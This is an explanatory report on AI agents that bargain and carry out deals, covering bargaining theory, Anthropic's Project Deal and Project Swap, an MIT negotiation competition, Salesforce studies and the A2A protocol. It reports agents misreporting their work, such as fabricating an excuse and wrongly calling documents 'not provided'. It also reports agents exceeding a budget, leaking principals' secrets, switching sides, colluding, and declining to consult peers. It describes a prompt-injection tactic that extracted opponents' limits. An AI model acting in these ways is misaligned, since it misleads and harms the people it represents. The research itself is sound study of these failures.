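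This rule is called the Nash bargaining solution. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed four conditions for a reasonable settlement, including that no other deal should be better for both sides and that two parties in identical positions should get identical results. Maximising the product of the gains is the only rule that meets all four. Here the rule gives the midpoint because the Arbiter treats every dollar as worth the same to both sides and gives them equal weight. If the designer gave the buyer twice the seller's weight, the price would be $940.

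### Why splitting the difference rewards a false limit

The midpoint is fair if both sides report their true limits, but each side can do better by misstating its own. If the customer reports a ceiling of $960 instead of $1,000, the Arbiter sets the price at $935 and the customer saves $20. Every dollar off the stated ceiling lowers the price by 50 cents. The seller can gain in the same way by overstating its minimum. But if the customer reports $930 and the seller reports $980, the Arbiter finds no agreement, and they lose a deal worth $90 to them together.

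Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed this kind of exchange, now usually called a double auction. A buyer and a seller each submit a sealed offer, and the two offers determine whether the sale happens and at what price. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, each offer depends on the party's own limit and its estimate of the other party's limit.

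A customer nearly always gains by bidding slightly below its true ceiling. If it bids a dollar below the ceiling, it loses only the deals in which the seller's offer was within a dollar of the ceiling, and it would have gained almost nothing from those. In every other deal, it saves 50 cents.

To see how far this goes, suppose each side knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $800 to $1,200. The best-known equilibrium for the midpoint rule is then:

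buyer's offer = ⅔ × ceiling + $300

seller's offer = ⅔ × floor + $366.67

If the buyer's ceiling is $1,000 and the seller's floor is $910, the buyer offers about $967 and the seller asks about $973, so there is no sale. The two trade only if the ceiling is at least $100 above the floor. Half of all possible pairs of buyer and seller would make a deal if everyone stated their true limits, but only 28% do. Because the lost deals are the least valuable, buyers and sellers still get 84% of the possible gains.

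Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved, also in 1983, that when the limits are private and their possible ranges overlap like this, every rule misses some worthwhile deals unless it forces someone to trade at a loss or an outsider pays a subsidy.

The Arbiter's coded bids stop a language model from giving in to a persuasive counterparty or revealing its limit in conversation. Hodjat considers this a real risk because developers train these models to be agreeable. But either side can still misstate its limit. A seller can program its software to add $40 to every floor, and a buyer can enter a falsely low ceiling in the mandate. Cognizant acknowledges that the method does not guarantee truthful bids.

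Cognizant also notes that the final price can reveal private limits. In the holiday example, a customer who knows its own ceiling of $1,000 and sees a price of $955 can work out that the seller's floor is exactly 2 × 955 − 1,000 = $910. If the same package is on sale next month, the customer can report a ceiling of $911 and pay $910.50. A persistent agent would have the earlier price in its memory, and a seller that expected this would start to inflate the floor it reports.

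Without a limit on repeat attempts, a buyer could learn the seller's lowest price before buying anything. It could report a maximum of $850, then $851, and so on until the Arbiter found an agreement at $910. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), which applies the Arbiter to hotel bookings, therefore restricts repeated negotiations over identical booking conditions. A buyer might still learn roughly the same price by asking about the following night.

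Both sides also have to trust the Arbiter's operator, whose system receives everyone's limits. Hodjat expects independent companies to take on this role and warns that they could become a bottleneck. The Arbiter is so far a demonstration, and Cognizant calls it a "minimum viable implementation".

### Terms other than price

The Arbiter's formula leaves out delivery dates, quality and cancellation terms, and any change in what the buyer wants requires a new negotiation. These restrictions can waste money. Suppose that getting the servers two weeks earlier is worth $300 per server to the buyer and costs Harlow $100. With faster delivery, the buyer's limit rises to $5,300 and Harlow's to $4,500, so the bargaining range widens from $600 to $800. Both companies can gain, but only if their agents discuss the date along with the price. Free text suits this because either agent can raise a term that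 nobody had listed.

The more terms the agents discuss, the more words they must interpret the same way. Harlow's agent may promise "delivery by 1 March" and mean that the servers will leave its warehouse that day, while the buyer's agent expects them at the data centre by then. A "three-year warranty" could mean that an engineer visits the site or that the buyer posts the broken machine back. Both agents would record the same words and report success, and the companies would discover the difference only when something went wrong.

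Two agents can agree on a message format and still misunderstand each other. Smith gave the machines in the Contract Net a simple common language, but noted that users still had the difficult job of specifying the content for each field of work. The FIPA standard (2000) let agents name the vocabulary they were using. In its example, one agent invites another to propose terms for selling 50 boxes of plums, and the message names a vocabulary called "fruit-market". This helps only if both agents have that vocabulary and it defines the size of a box. An agent can also reply that it did not understand a message, but this does not help when each agent is sure that it did.

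More recent proposals would have agents agree on what their words mean before they negotiate a deal. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes adding two layers to today's network standards, one to structure messages and one in which agents negotiate the meaning of the words they use. Salesforce proposes a "semantic layer" between free-form language and rigid software interfaces. The layer should also keep clear whose interests each agent represents.

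Companies already share definitions for some terms, such as Incoterms, a published set of delivery codes used in international trade. Under the code FCA, Harlow has delivered when it hands the servers to the buyer's carrier. Under DAP, it has delivered when the servers reach the agreed destination, ready for unloading. If the agents write "DAP" and an address instead of "delivery", they remove the doubt about 1 March. No such code exists for "suitable for heavy workloads", so the agents would have to replace that promise with specifications that someone can check, such as memory, processor model and hours of continuous operation.

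## How well agents bargain for the people they represent

When agents haggle in free text, the result depends on each agent's skill, which the principal can't easily judge from the outcome. A company that gets forty servers at $4,750 each doesn't know whether a better agent would have got them for $4,500. Researchers have therefore had agents bargain over the same goods many times, changing the model or its instructions between runs. They have also checked whether agents understand what their principals want and keep acting in their principals' interests.

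### A second-hand market with no people in it

The fullest test with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office who had belongings to sell. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for their agent's purchases and sales.

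The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the office messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Offers had no fixed format. The employees had no contact with their agents after the interview, so no agent could consult the employee it represented before committing to a price.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real. Employees learned which market it was after filling in a survey, then met and handed over the goods.

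The agents in the real market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. An agent acting for one employee, Rowan, announced that it wanted a bike and could spend up to $100. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. Rowan's agent bid $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed on that price. Announcing the budget revealed little, since everyone had the same $100.

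The agents had more trouble with facts they hadn't been told. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and blamed a house move it had made up. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, but a supplier's agent that made up a delivery date could lose its principal a customer.

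Anthropic adds in a footnote that leaving people out in this way does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world. The participants in the market were volunteers who worked together and had little reason to cheat.

### What a stronger model was worth

The two mixed markets show how much the choice of model mattered. The last column of the table gives the probability that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if the model made no difference. Researchers usually treat a gap as statistically significant if that probability is below 5%.

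| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the stronger model was worth about 13% of that price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. The gap was much wider for some items. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid up its asking price of $60. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Rowan's bike sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another, where Haiku was selling.

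The price estimates compare only items that sold at least twice across the four markets, because raw averages can mislead. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods. The price estimates could still be somewhat too high, because Anthropic could randomly assign the models but not the deals, and Opus agents may have been better at spotting good opportunities.

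The employees with weaker agents seem not to have noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06. In the survey, they also saw what their agents had bought and sold in each of the four markets, without the models' names, and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

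This is weaker evidence than it first appears. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would still turn up about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to detect a moderate preference reliably, so some of them may have noticed the difference. In the real market, the average employee bought 2.7 items and sold 2.7, so a better agent would have been worth only about $14 to each of them. People might overlook $14 when also deciding whether they prefer a plush dog to a set of books. The same percentage of a salary or a year's rent would be much harder to miss, if the person had something to compare it with.

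A separate experiment suggests that the gap can be narrower for ordinary retail goods. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when both agents were equally capable. New products have well-known prices, which may give a clever seller less room to raise the price than a used bike does. On forty servers at $4,750 each, 2% would still come to $3,800.

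### Agents that don't know what their principals want

Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, describes a more controlled experiment with books. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor. The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 employees took part.

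This time Anthropic could measure how well the agents understood people. Each employee ranked ten books, and the agent ranked the same ten from what it had learned in the conversation. The agent and the employee agreed on which of two books was better in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But if the pairs involved in swaps were typical, then when an agent swapped a book for one it ranked higher, the employee would have preferred to keep the first book about four times in ten.

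Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The duplicate snowboard was the same kind of failure, since better haggling would only have lowered its price.

Half the agents in the experiment were told to be ruthless, and the other half to make sure everyone else also went home with a book they liked. According to Clubic, the second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the first. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, telling an agent to be ruthless raised its score by 0.02, while replacing Haiku with Opus raised it by 0.12.

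Both gains are in a score based on Claude's own ranking of the books, so a higher score means that the agent got more of what it believed its principal wanted. Because that belief was often wrong, the gains could be smaller when measured by the principals' actual preferences.

A company can avoid some of this trouble by writing down what it needs, for example forty servers with a certain processor by a certain date. It may still leave out something every purchasing manager there knows, such as that the loading bay closes on Fridays. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article about the experiment in the Swedish publication Realtid, reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with human brokers and advisers, who have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

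### Warm agents and tough ones

Anthropic's two experiments suggest that a principal gains little by telling an agent to bargain aggressively. In Project Deal, sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the remaining gain was about $1 and could easily have been chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less than other buyers.

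A much larger experiment found that instructions can matter a great deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, held by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The first version of the paper covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

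Every entrant's agent negotiated against every other's in three situations: the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The agents negotiated only the price of the chair, but in the other two they could also trade one term against another. The researchers recorded how much each agent gained, how much both sides gained together, how many turns the agents needed and how the other agent rated the experience.

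All the agents used the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so any difference between them came from their instructions. This probably explains much of the contrast with Anthropic's results. In Project Deal, the typical instruction on style was a remark in an interview, and the effect of the model could outweigh it, whereas the MIT entrants tested and rewrote whole strategies over several days.

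To compare styles, the researchers had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often. They thanked the other side more and phrased proposals as possibilities, not demands. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents did, while dominant agents got more.

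Tough agents get better terms but close fewer deals, so the better style depends on how often talks fail. Suppose a tough buyer's agent saves $300 per server but closes only half its negotiations, while a warm one saves $250 and closes 70%. On average, the tough agent saves $150 per server it tries to buy and the warm one saves $175. In the lease and job-offer negotiations, warm agents earned more points overall because their extra deals outweighed their poorer terms.

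The study's press release, MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, describes this as warm agents consistently beating cold ones. That holds only if a failed negotiation leaves the agent's side much worse off. A buyer with two other server suppliers loses little if talks with one supplier fail, and could reasonably choose a tougher agent. The finding is also a correlation, because the entrants chose their agents' styles, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways.

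Before bargaining, the agent in the best all-round entry had to write an analysis of its role, the value of each term, the prices it could accept, the other side's likely priorities and the strategies open to it. Its instructions also protected these notes from the other agent. The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gains, the 99th for joint gains and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. Human negotiators get much the same advice about preparation but often lack the time to follow it.

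### Getting the other agent to reveal its limit

The entry that won the most for its own side, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that got the opposing agent to reveal what it was prepared to offer. If the opponent then proposed anything worse, the agent answered with a question recommended by the negotiation trainer Chris Voss: "How am I supposed to do that?"

If Harlow's agent learned the buyer's $5,000 limit this way, it could turn down every lower offer, and the buyer's agent would still report the purchase at $5,000 as a success. No human buyer would reveal a confidential limit just because an email contained an instruction to do so. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that established negotiation theory does not cover this tactic.

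Taivo Pungas of Pactum, the company whose agents bargain with Walmart's suppliers, wrote the entry. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, he describes gentler methods that also often exposed an agent's limit, such as asking it to repeat its offers or proposing slightly worse terms each time. These methods are harder to filter out than a planted command because honest negotiators use them too.

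Inject+Voss did not win the competition, because the overall ranking also counted how opposing agents rated each negotiation, and their ratings put it in the bottom 4%. The researchers take this as a sign that exploitation undermines itself. That might not be true in a single deal, because the buyer has already paid by the time its agent gives a poor rating. The rating would matter if the buyer's agent remembered the deal and avoided the supplier next time, but the competition tested only single encounters. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, cheap model, so the result doesn't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would give up their limits.

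### Agents that change sides

An agent can also fail its principal when nobody is trying to trick it. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce's AI research group, found that agents sometimes drop their role mid-conversation and start to argue for the other side, which the study calls echoing. In one conversation, an agent that was supposed to book a room for a customer started to talk like the hotel and put together a package. The hotel's agent didn't correct it and accepted the package.

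Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* uses an invented example to show how an agent can fail the customer it represents. The customer wants to return shoes that don't fit, and the shop's agent asks for a 15% restocking fee. The customer's agent calls the fee reasonable, then says the shop should probably charge more. The customer ends up keeping the shoes and paying a 25% fee.

The study covered more than 2,500 conversations in which a customer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent had its own tools and private goals. The researchers tried 22 versions of the customer's model and three of the seller's. They used GPT-4o to judge whether either agent in each completed conversation had taken on the other's role. Human reviewers agreed with its classifications in 91% of a sample of 150.

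| Customer's model | Share of conversations with echoing, by type of deal |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73% |
| GPT-4o | 17% (business supplies) to 58% (cars) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10% |

The lowest rates are uncertain, because the judge is wrong in about one case in eleven and its errors alone could produce a rate of a few percent. The high rates are far too large to come from such errors. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since two of Meta's open Llama models, one of them quite small, had rates of only about 9% and 12%.

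Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less often than those that didn't (in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7%), and how long they reasoned made almost no difference. Explicitly instructing agents to represent only the customer's interests didn't eliminate echoing in the models most prone to it. Reminding agents of their role every few turns made the conversations disorderly.

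A simple change of format worked better. The researchers required each reply to have two fields, one for the agent to name its own role and one for its message to the other side, and echoing fell to 9%. But they tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so part of the apparent drop comes from leaving out Gemini, which had some of the highest rates of echoing.

Adam Earle, who leads the Salesforce team, blames echoing on training that makes models helpful and agreeable. Two such models can keep agreeing with each other, whereas a person would stop the conversation and object. But agreeableness alone doesn't explain why the customer's agent switched sides more often than the seller's. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models have seen more examples of the company's side of such conversations, so an agent playing the customer takes on the more familiar role. If they are right, echoing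 will tend to favor sellers. The evidence for this is limited, since the study varied the customer's model much more than the seller's.

A company that judged its agents by completed purchases would not notice echoing. About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those, so every case they found would count as a success. A company that read only the opening messages would also miss it, because echoing typically began around the eighth turn.

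### Overspending, first offers and collusion

An agent can bargain for its principal and still ignore a limit the principal set. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to get a $1,000 iPhone for $500. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, going $400 over budget. The model may have treated getting a discount as the goal and the budget as a preference. Software that refuses any payment above $500 would have prevented the purchase, regardless of how the model understood its task.

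Agents also have difficulty choosing among many sellers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, compare offers from the businesses' agents, and pay. The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search gave them ideal matches, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to take the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The Contract Net's fixed deadline would remove this advantage if the buyer's agent waited for it and compared all the bids.

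Sellers' agents might also cooperate at the buyer's expense. Clubic reports that in July 2026 the French competition authority relayed several companies' concern that agents negotiating prices with each other could end up colluding. The following month, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported collusion, sabotage and failures of coordination in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The experiments didn't test bargaining, so they don't show how likely suppliers' agents are to fix prices. Agents in them worked together efficiently when one could treat another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but did worse when the other was a long-lived peer with its own goals, as a persistent agent at another company would be.

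### Who gains from a cheap negotiator

The main argument for agent bargaining is that negotiation takes time that many people and companies don't have. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using Pactum's agents in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. A tenant or a job applicant is in a similar position, because hiring a professional would cost more than the likely gain. According to NDTV Profit, Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, told the Financial Times that AI could give such people access to expert negotiation. In Anthropic's survey after Project Deal, 46% of respondents said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used.

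Vaccaro also warns that if the best agents go mainly to the wealthiest people, they will increase those people's existing advantage. In the United States, personal agents now negotiate their users' bills with customer service departments, and access to these agents already differs. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its agent, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, only to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and that Meta charges users who exceed a free allowance. Since the model affected results more than the instructions did in both of Anthropic's experiments, a user with a weaker agent probably can't make up the difference by writing better instructions.

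Whether a weak agent leaves its principal worse off depends on what would have happened without it. The owner of the folding bike got $38 with Haiku and would have got $65 with Opus, but if the bike would otherwise have stayed in the garage, $38 is still a gain. A lease or a salary would be negotiated anyway, so a tenant who sends a weak agent to face a landlord's strong one might do worse than by haggling in person. Project Deal had no market in which people bargained for themselves, so its results can't show whether this happens.

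People normally drop an adviser who serves them badly, but only if they notice. The employees in Project Deal saw four results for the same belongings side by side, and many still didn't prefer the better agent's work. An ordinary user would see only one price and a message that the deal was done. A company that buys servers every quarter can compare the price with earlier invoices and competing quotes, but someone who rents a flat once in five years has very little to compare the rent with.

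According to the Financial Times report summarised by NDTV Profit, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers represent a client while still respecting a fair outcome. It is also considering how often an agent should return to its principal for guidance, and how far it should trust the agent on the other side. Checking in more often could have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, and would have involved people in a market where agents made 186 deals without them.

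## How the agreed work is carried out and where it goes wrong

Suppose the buyer's agent has accepted Harlow's offer of forty servers at $4,750 each, with delivery in three weeks. The two agents now have to keep track of the job for longer than a network connection or a single conversation with a language model is likely to last. A2A gives them a shared record of the job, called a task. Keeping that record is easier than doing the job well. In experiments, agents with working connections have failed to ask for documents they needed, believed false claims and given away secrets, and still reported success.

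### The states of a task

When the order arrives, Harlow's agent can open a task or answer with a plain message, which is enough for a quick question. If it opens a task, Harlow's system gives the task an ID, and the task moves through the states below.

| State | Kind | In the server purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | Harlow's system has received the order |
| Working | Active | Harlow's agent reserves the servers and books a carrier |
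| Input required | Interrupted | Harlow's agent needs to know when the loading bay is open |
| Authentication required | Interrupted | The carrier needs permission to book a slot in the buyer's delivery system |
| Completed | Final | Harlow's agent reports that the servers have arrived |
| Failed | Final | Harlow's agent reports that it could not deliver |
| Cancelled | Final | Harlow's agent has stopped work before the end, for example because the buyer asked it to |
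| Rejected | Final | Harlow's agent declines the job, at the start or later |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* adds a ninth value for a task whose state is unknown.

Harlow's agent reports on its own work. The buyer's agent can send messages and request cancellation, but the specification does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. A2A has no step for the buyer to confirm that the goods arrived, so "completed" means only that Harlow's agent has reported the job finished. A task that has reached a final state cannot be reopened. If two servers turn out to be broken, the buyer's agent has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one by its ID.

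### Who answers when a task pauses

The specification defines "input required" as a need for additional user input, but A2A labels every message from the client "user", even when the client is an agent. The client restarts the task by sending a new message with the same task ID. If Harlow's agent asks when the loading bay is open, the buyer's agent can answer from memory. A2A messages have no standard field that would show Harlow whether a person wrote the reply.

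The buyer's developers decide whether to involve a person. *Advanced*, a documentation page for the agent-building framework AG2, describes a client that passes the question to a function on the buyer's side. In the example code, the function waits for a person to type an answer. A developer could replace that function with one that calls a language model, and Harlow's agent would see no difference.

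"Authentication required" covers permissions as well as logins. Suppose Harlow's agent has delegated the shipping to a carrier's agent, which needs permission to book a delivery slot at the buyer's data centre. The carrier's agent pauses its task. Harlow's agent can't grant the permission, so it pauses its own task with the buyer, which passes the request to the buyer's agent. Under the specification, the buyer's agent can reply to negotiate, correct or reject the request, contact "another human, agent, or service", or supply the permission itself. If it has the necessary rights, it can restart both tasks without involving a person at any of the three companies.

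AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes such a request as moving up the chain until it reaches "ultimately someone" who can decide. The specification lets each company choose whether to include an approval point, so there may be no person at the end of the chain. In one of its examples, an agent does need human approval before a destructive action. AGNTCY also notes that a working draft leaves open what the resulting permission covers and how long it lasts, so the carrier might book its slot after its permission has expired.

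Some companies may prefer to have software handle the pause at both ends. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a gateway that checks outgoing requests for a second access token. If the token is missing, the gateway returns a response that authentication is required and includes where the agent can get a token. A person may still have to log in once to create it.

### Keeping track of a task for weeks

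By default, an A2A client that sends a message waits until the task finishes or pauses. Ghumare points out that this works for a five-second answer but makes longer jobs time out. For a three-week order, the buyer's agent would ask for an immediate reply, store the task ID and disconnect. It can then follow progress through polling, streaming or callbacks.

With polling, the buyer's agent asks for the task's state at intervals. This works even if the buyer's firewall blocks all incoming connections, but hourly checks over three weeks would take 504 requests, nearly all of which would return nothing new. If the agent checked only once a day, Harlow's question about the loading bay could go unanswered for a day.

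With streaming, Harlow's system sends each update over a connection that stays open, so updates arrive immediately and in order. If the connection drops, the buyer's agent can subscribe again and first gets the task's current state, though it may have missed messages sent while it was disconnected. Streaming suits jobs that last minutes or hours better than it suits a delivery from a warehouse.

Callbacks, which A2A calls push notifications, suit the server order best. The buyer's agent registers a web address, and Harlow's system posts a short notice there whenever the task changes, until the task ends. Neither company has to keep a connection open or a model running between notices. When a notice arrives, the buyer's harness can start a new model session, load the agent's notes on the order and have the agent respond. A persistent agent can work this way for months in sessions that each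 last only minutes.

Notices can still go missing or arrive twice. Harlow's system must try to deliver each one at least once, but it may stop after repeated failures, so a careful buyer would also poll the system occasionally. Harlow may also delete finished tasks, so the buyer needs its own copy of any records it might later need as evidence.

A lost connection is riskier when the buyer's agent is placing the order. If the line drops just after the agent sends its message, the agent can't tell whether Harlow received it and may send the order again. Harlow's agent can recognise the repeat if both messages have the same ID, but the specification doesn't require this check. If Harlow's agent treats the repeat as a new order, the buyer could end up with eighty servers.

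### A study of 488 scenarios

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Salesforce researchers Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do once such a connection works. They analysed more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, and had private documents, tools and login details, as well as instructions from its own principal. Agents could look each other up in a directory and exchange messages but could not open each other's files, and no agent could complete the job alone. A lead agent submitted the final result; in negotiations, each side filed its own record of the deal.

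| Principals' interests | Type of work | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Legal documents, customer records, risk management, data requests | 374 |
| Partly shared | Software releases, security incidents | 56 |
| Opposed | Markets, auctions and disputes, contract negotiations | 58 |

Only the 58 scenarios with opposed interests resemble the server purchase. However, the models were recent and included Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, two versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex, and Grok 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor.

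For each run, the researchers compared what the agents had done on their machines, whether the submitted result was correct, and how each agent had treated its own principal in its messages. They could therefore check a statement such as "I have no access" against what the agent had actually tried. They sorted the failures into 20 kinds in four groups.

| Group | Kinds | What goes wrong | What it could mean for the servers |
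|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent doesn't contact the one that has what it needs, or changes the job in passing it on | Harlow's agent forgets to tell the carrier about the deadline |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | An agent is wrong about what the other side has, or the two sides' records disagree | One company records 1 March as the arrival date, the other as the dispatch date |
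| Verification | 4 | An agent relies on an unchecked claim, or notices a problem and does nothing | The buyer's agent pays because Harlow's agent reports delivery |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent acts against its principal or breaks the rules of the exchange | The buyer's agent reveals its $5,000 limit |

### Agents that don't ask

In one legal scenario, a lead agent running Claude had to draft a notice telling people to preserve documents for a lawsuit. The directory listed four specialists' agents, but the lead contacted none of them because it decided they had "no role in this deliverable". Its draft still scored 0.75 out of 1.

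Whether a lead agent contacted others depended mainly on how the researchers worded the task. If the task named the documents that other agents held, the lead usually wrote to those agents. If it didn't, the lead often worked from its own files, although the directory of agents was just as available. In 46 runs, lead agents built on Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the agents listed. In one of the exceptions, a Codex lead noticed that its assignment referred to eight documents and that it had only four, so it asked another agent for the rest.

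Some of this silence came from caution. A Claude agent reviewing an employee handbook explained that it saw no reason to send legally privileged work to agents that hadn't requested it. That is a good reason not to send documents, but the agent could have asked what the others had without sending them anything.

Contacting the right agent doesn't help if that agent misjudges its own abilities. In another scenario, a team needed the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, and only one agent could reach the internet. When its built-in browsing tool failed, it replied that it couldn't look anything up, and the team scored zero. In a different run, an agent with internet access used a command-line program instead and found that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0.

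An agent can also get a good answer and fail to use it. While handling a request for a customer discount, a coordinating agent asked the legal agent for any decision on file. The legal agent returned one that approved the offer but limited price protection to 12 months and renewal increases to 7%. The coordinator never passed these limits to the agent that updated the customer's record. If Harlow's agent failed to pass on a delivery deadline, the carrier could follow its instructions exactly and still deliver late.

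### Records that don't match

An agent that doesn't ask for information can end up making a false statement. A Codex agent comparing market-share estimates for an antitrust case filed a report that listed an expert's report and a sales file as "not provided", although two agents in its directory had these documents and it had written to neither. A lawyer reading the report would reasonably conclude that nobody had them. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell this kind of mistake from a deliberate lie without the agent's logs, which the other company normally can't see.

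Lead agents also filed their results before the others had replied, and this happened more often in larger teams. In one run, the lead waited four times while four agents sent questions back and forth, and then it filed. The specialist that held the expert's report then tried to send its assessment, but the lead was no longer receiving messages, so the specialist saved the work to a folder on its own machine.

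Some agents tried to make sure their records matched. In a negotiation over cloud computing, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the full terms, including a monthly commitment of $7,900 and a 12% discount, so that "our two copies reconcile line by line". It asked the seller to report any difference before the terms were filed. The same step would catch the disagreement over what "delivery by 1 March" means, if the agents spelled out the term. But A2A does not require agents to compare their records, so a company has to build the step in or rely on its agent to do it unprompted.

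### Claims that nobody checks

The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a document or other source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation or compared a claim with records they already had. The finding relies partly on software that labelled the runs and may have missed a few cases, but checks against a source were at best very rare.

Noticing a contradiction often made no difference. In one scenario, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents by 26 September. The merchant's agent told it that only two were left and that the factory would need 18 days to supply more, although the warehouse had 40. The shopper's agent saw on a public warehouse board that a carton of the same tents was due to leave on 11 September and told the merchant's agent that this "does not add up". The merchant's agent repeated its claim, and the shopper's agent gave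 up.

The shopper's agent could not have forced the merchant to sell, so how much of this was its fault is debatable. A dispute over a $428 payment is a clearer case, because the marketplace holding the money had an agent with the power to decide. The buyer's agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address, and the two sides gave different tracking numbers. The seller's agent said the postcode on its delivery matched the order, although its own record showed a different postcode. The marketplace's agent accepted the seller's claim and kept the money on hold, although the rules called for a refund.

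Agents did check when the procedure required it. In one software scenario, a release agent had to test a file from another agent before approving it. The release agent rejected the first version because its results differed from the expected ones by up to 13.77. Later versions showed no difference and passed. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that unless the procedure includes a check, a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member. In the server purchase, this would be a reason to make payment depend on the carrier's delivery record rather than on a message from Harlow's agent.

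### Successful deals with hidden failures

In one negotiation, a software vendor had breached its service contract, and its agent had to agree on compensation with the client's agent. They settled on $24,000 in credits and a promise of 99.95% uptime. The agents filed matching records, and the settlement passed all ten checks of the outcome. But to refuse a credit for one incident, the vendor's agent had revealed findings about the incident's cause, which its principal had told it to keep private.

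The model that judged conduct rated this disclosure 4 out of 10. Higher scores seem to mean worse conduct, because the judge gave a 9 to a seller's agent that revealed its reservation price in a lease negotiation. That agent had already closed the deal and was confirming what it had filed when it pasted in its private analysis, including the $350,000 minimum. The disclosure came too late to affect the price of that lease, but it would be valuable to a persistent agent negotiating the renewal.

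A contract can also pass every check and still be worse than it needed to be. In 73 of 175 valid agreements (42%), the two sides filed matching contracts even though other terms would have made at least one side better off without hurting the other. In the server example, agents that never discussed faster delivery would cost their companies a combined $8,000, and their matching records would not show the loss. One seller's agent in the study accepted the buyer's first offer of $17,400 because it exceeded the $16,000 minimum, although the agent's files listed another term that would have earned the seller more.

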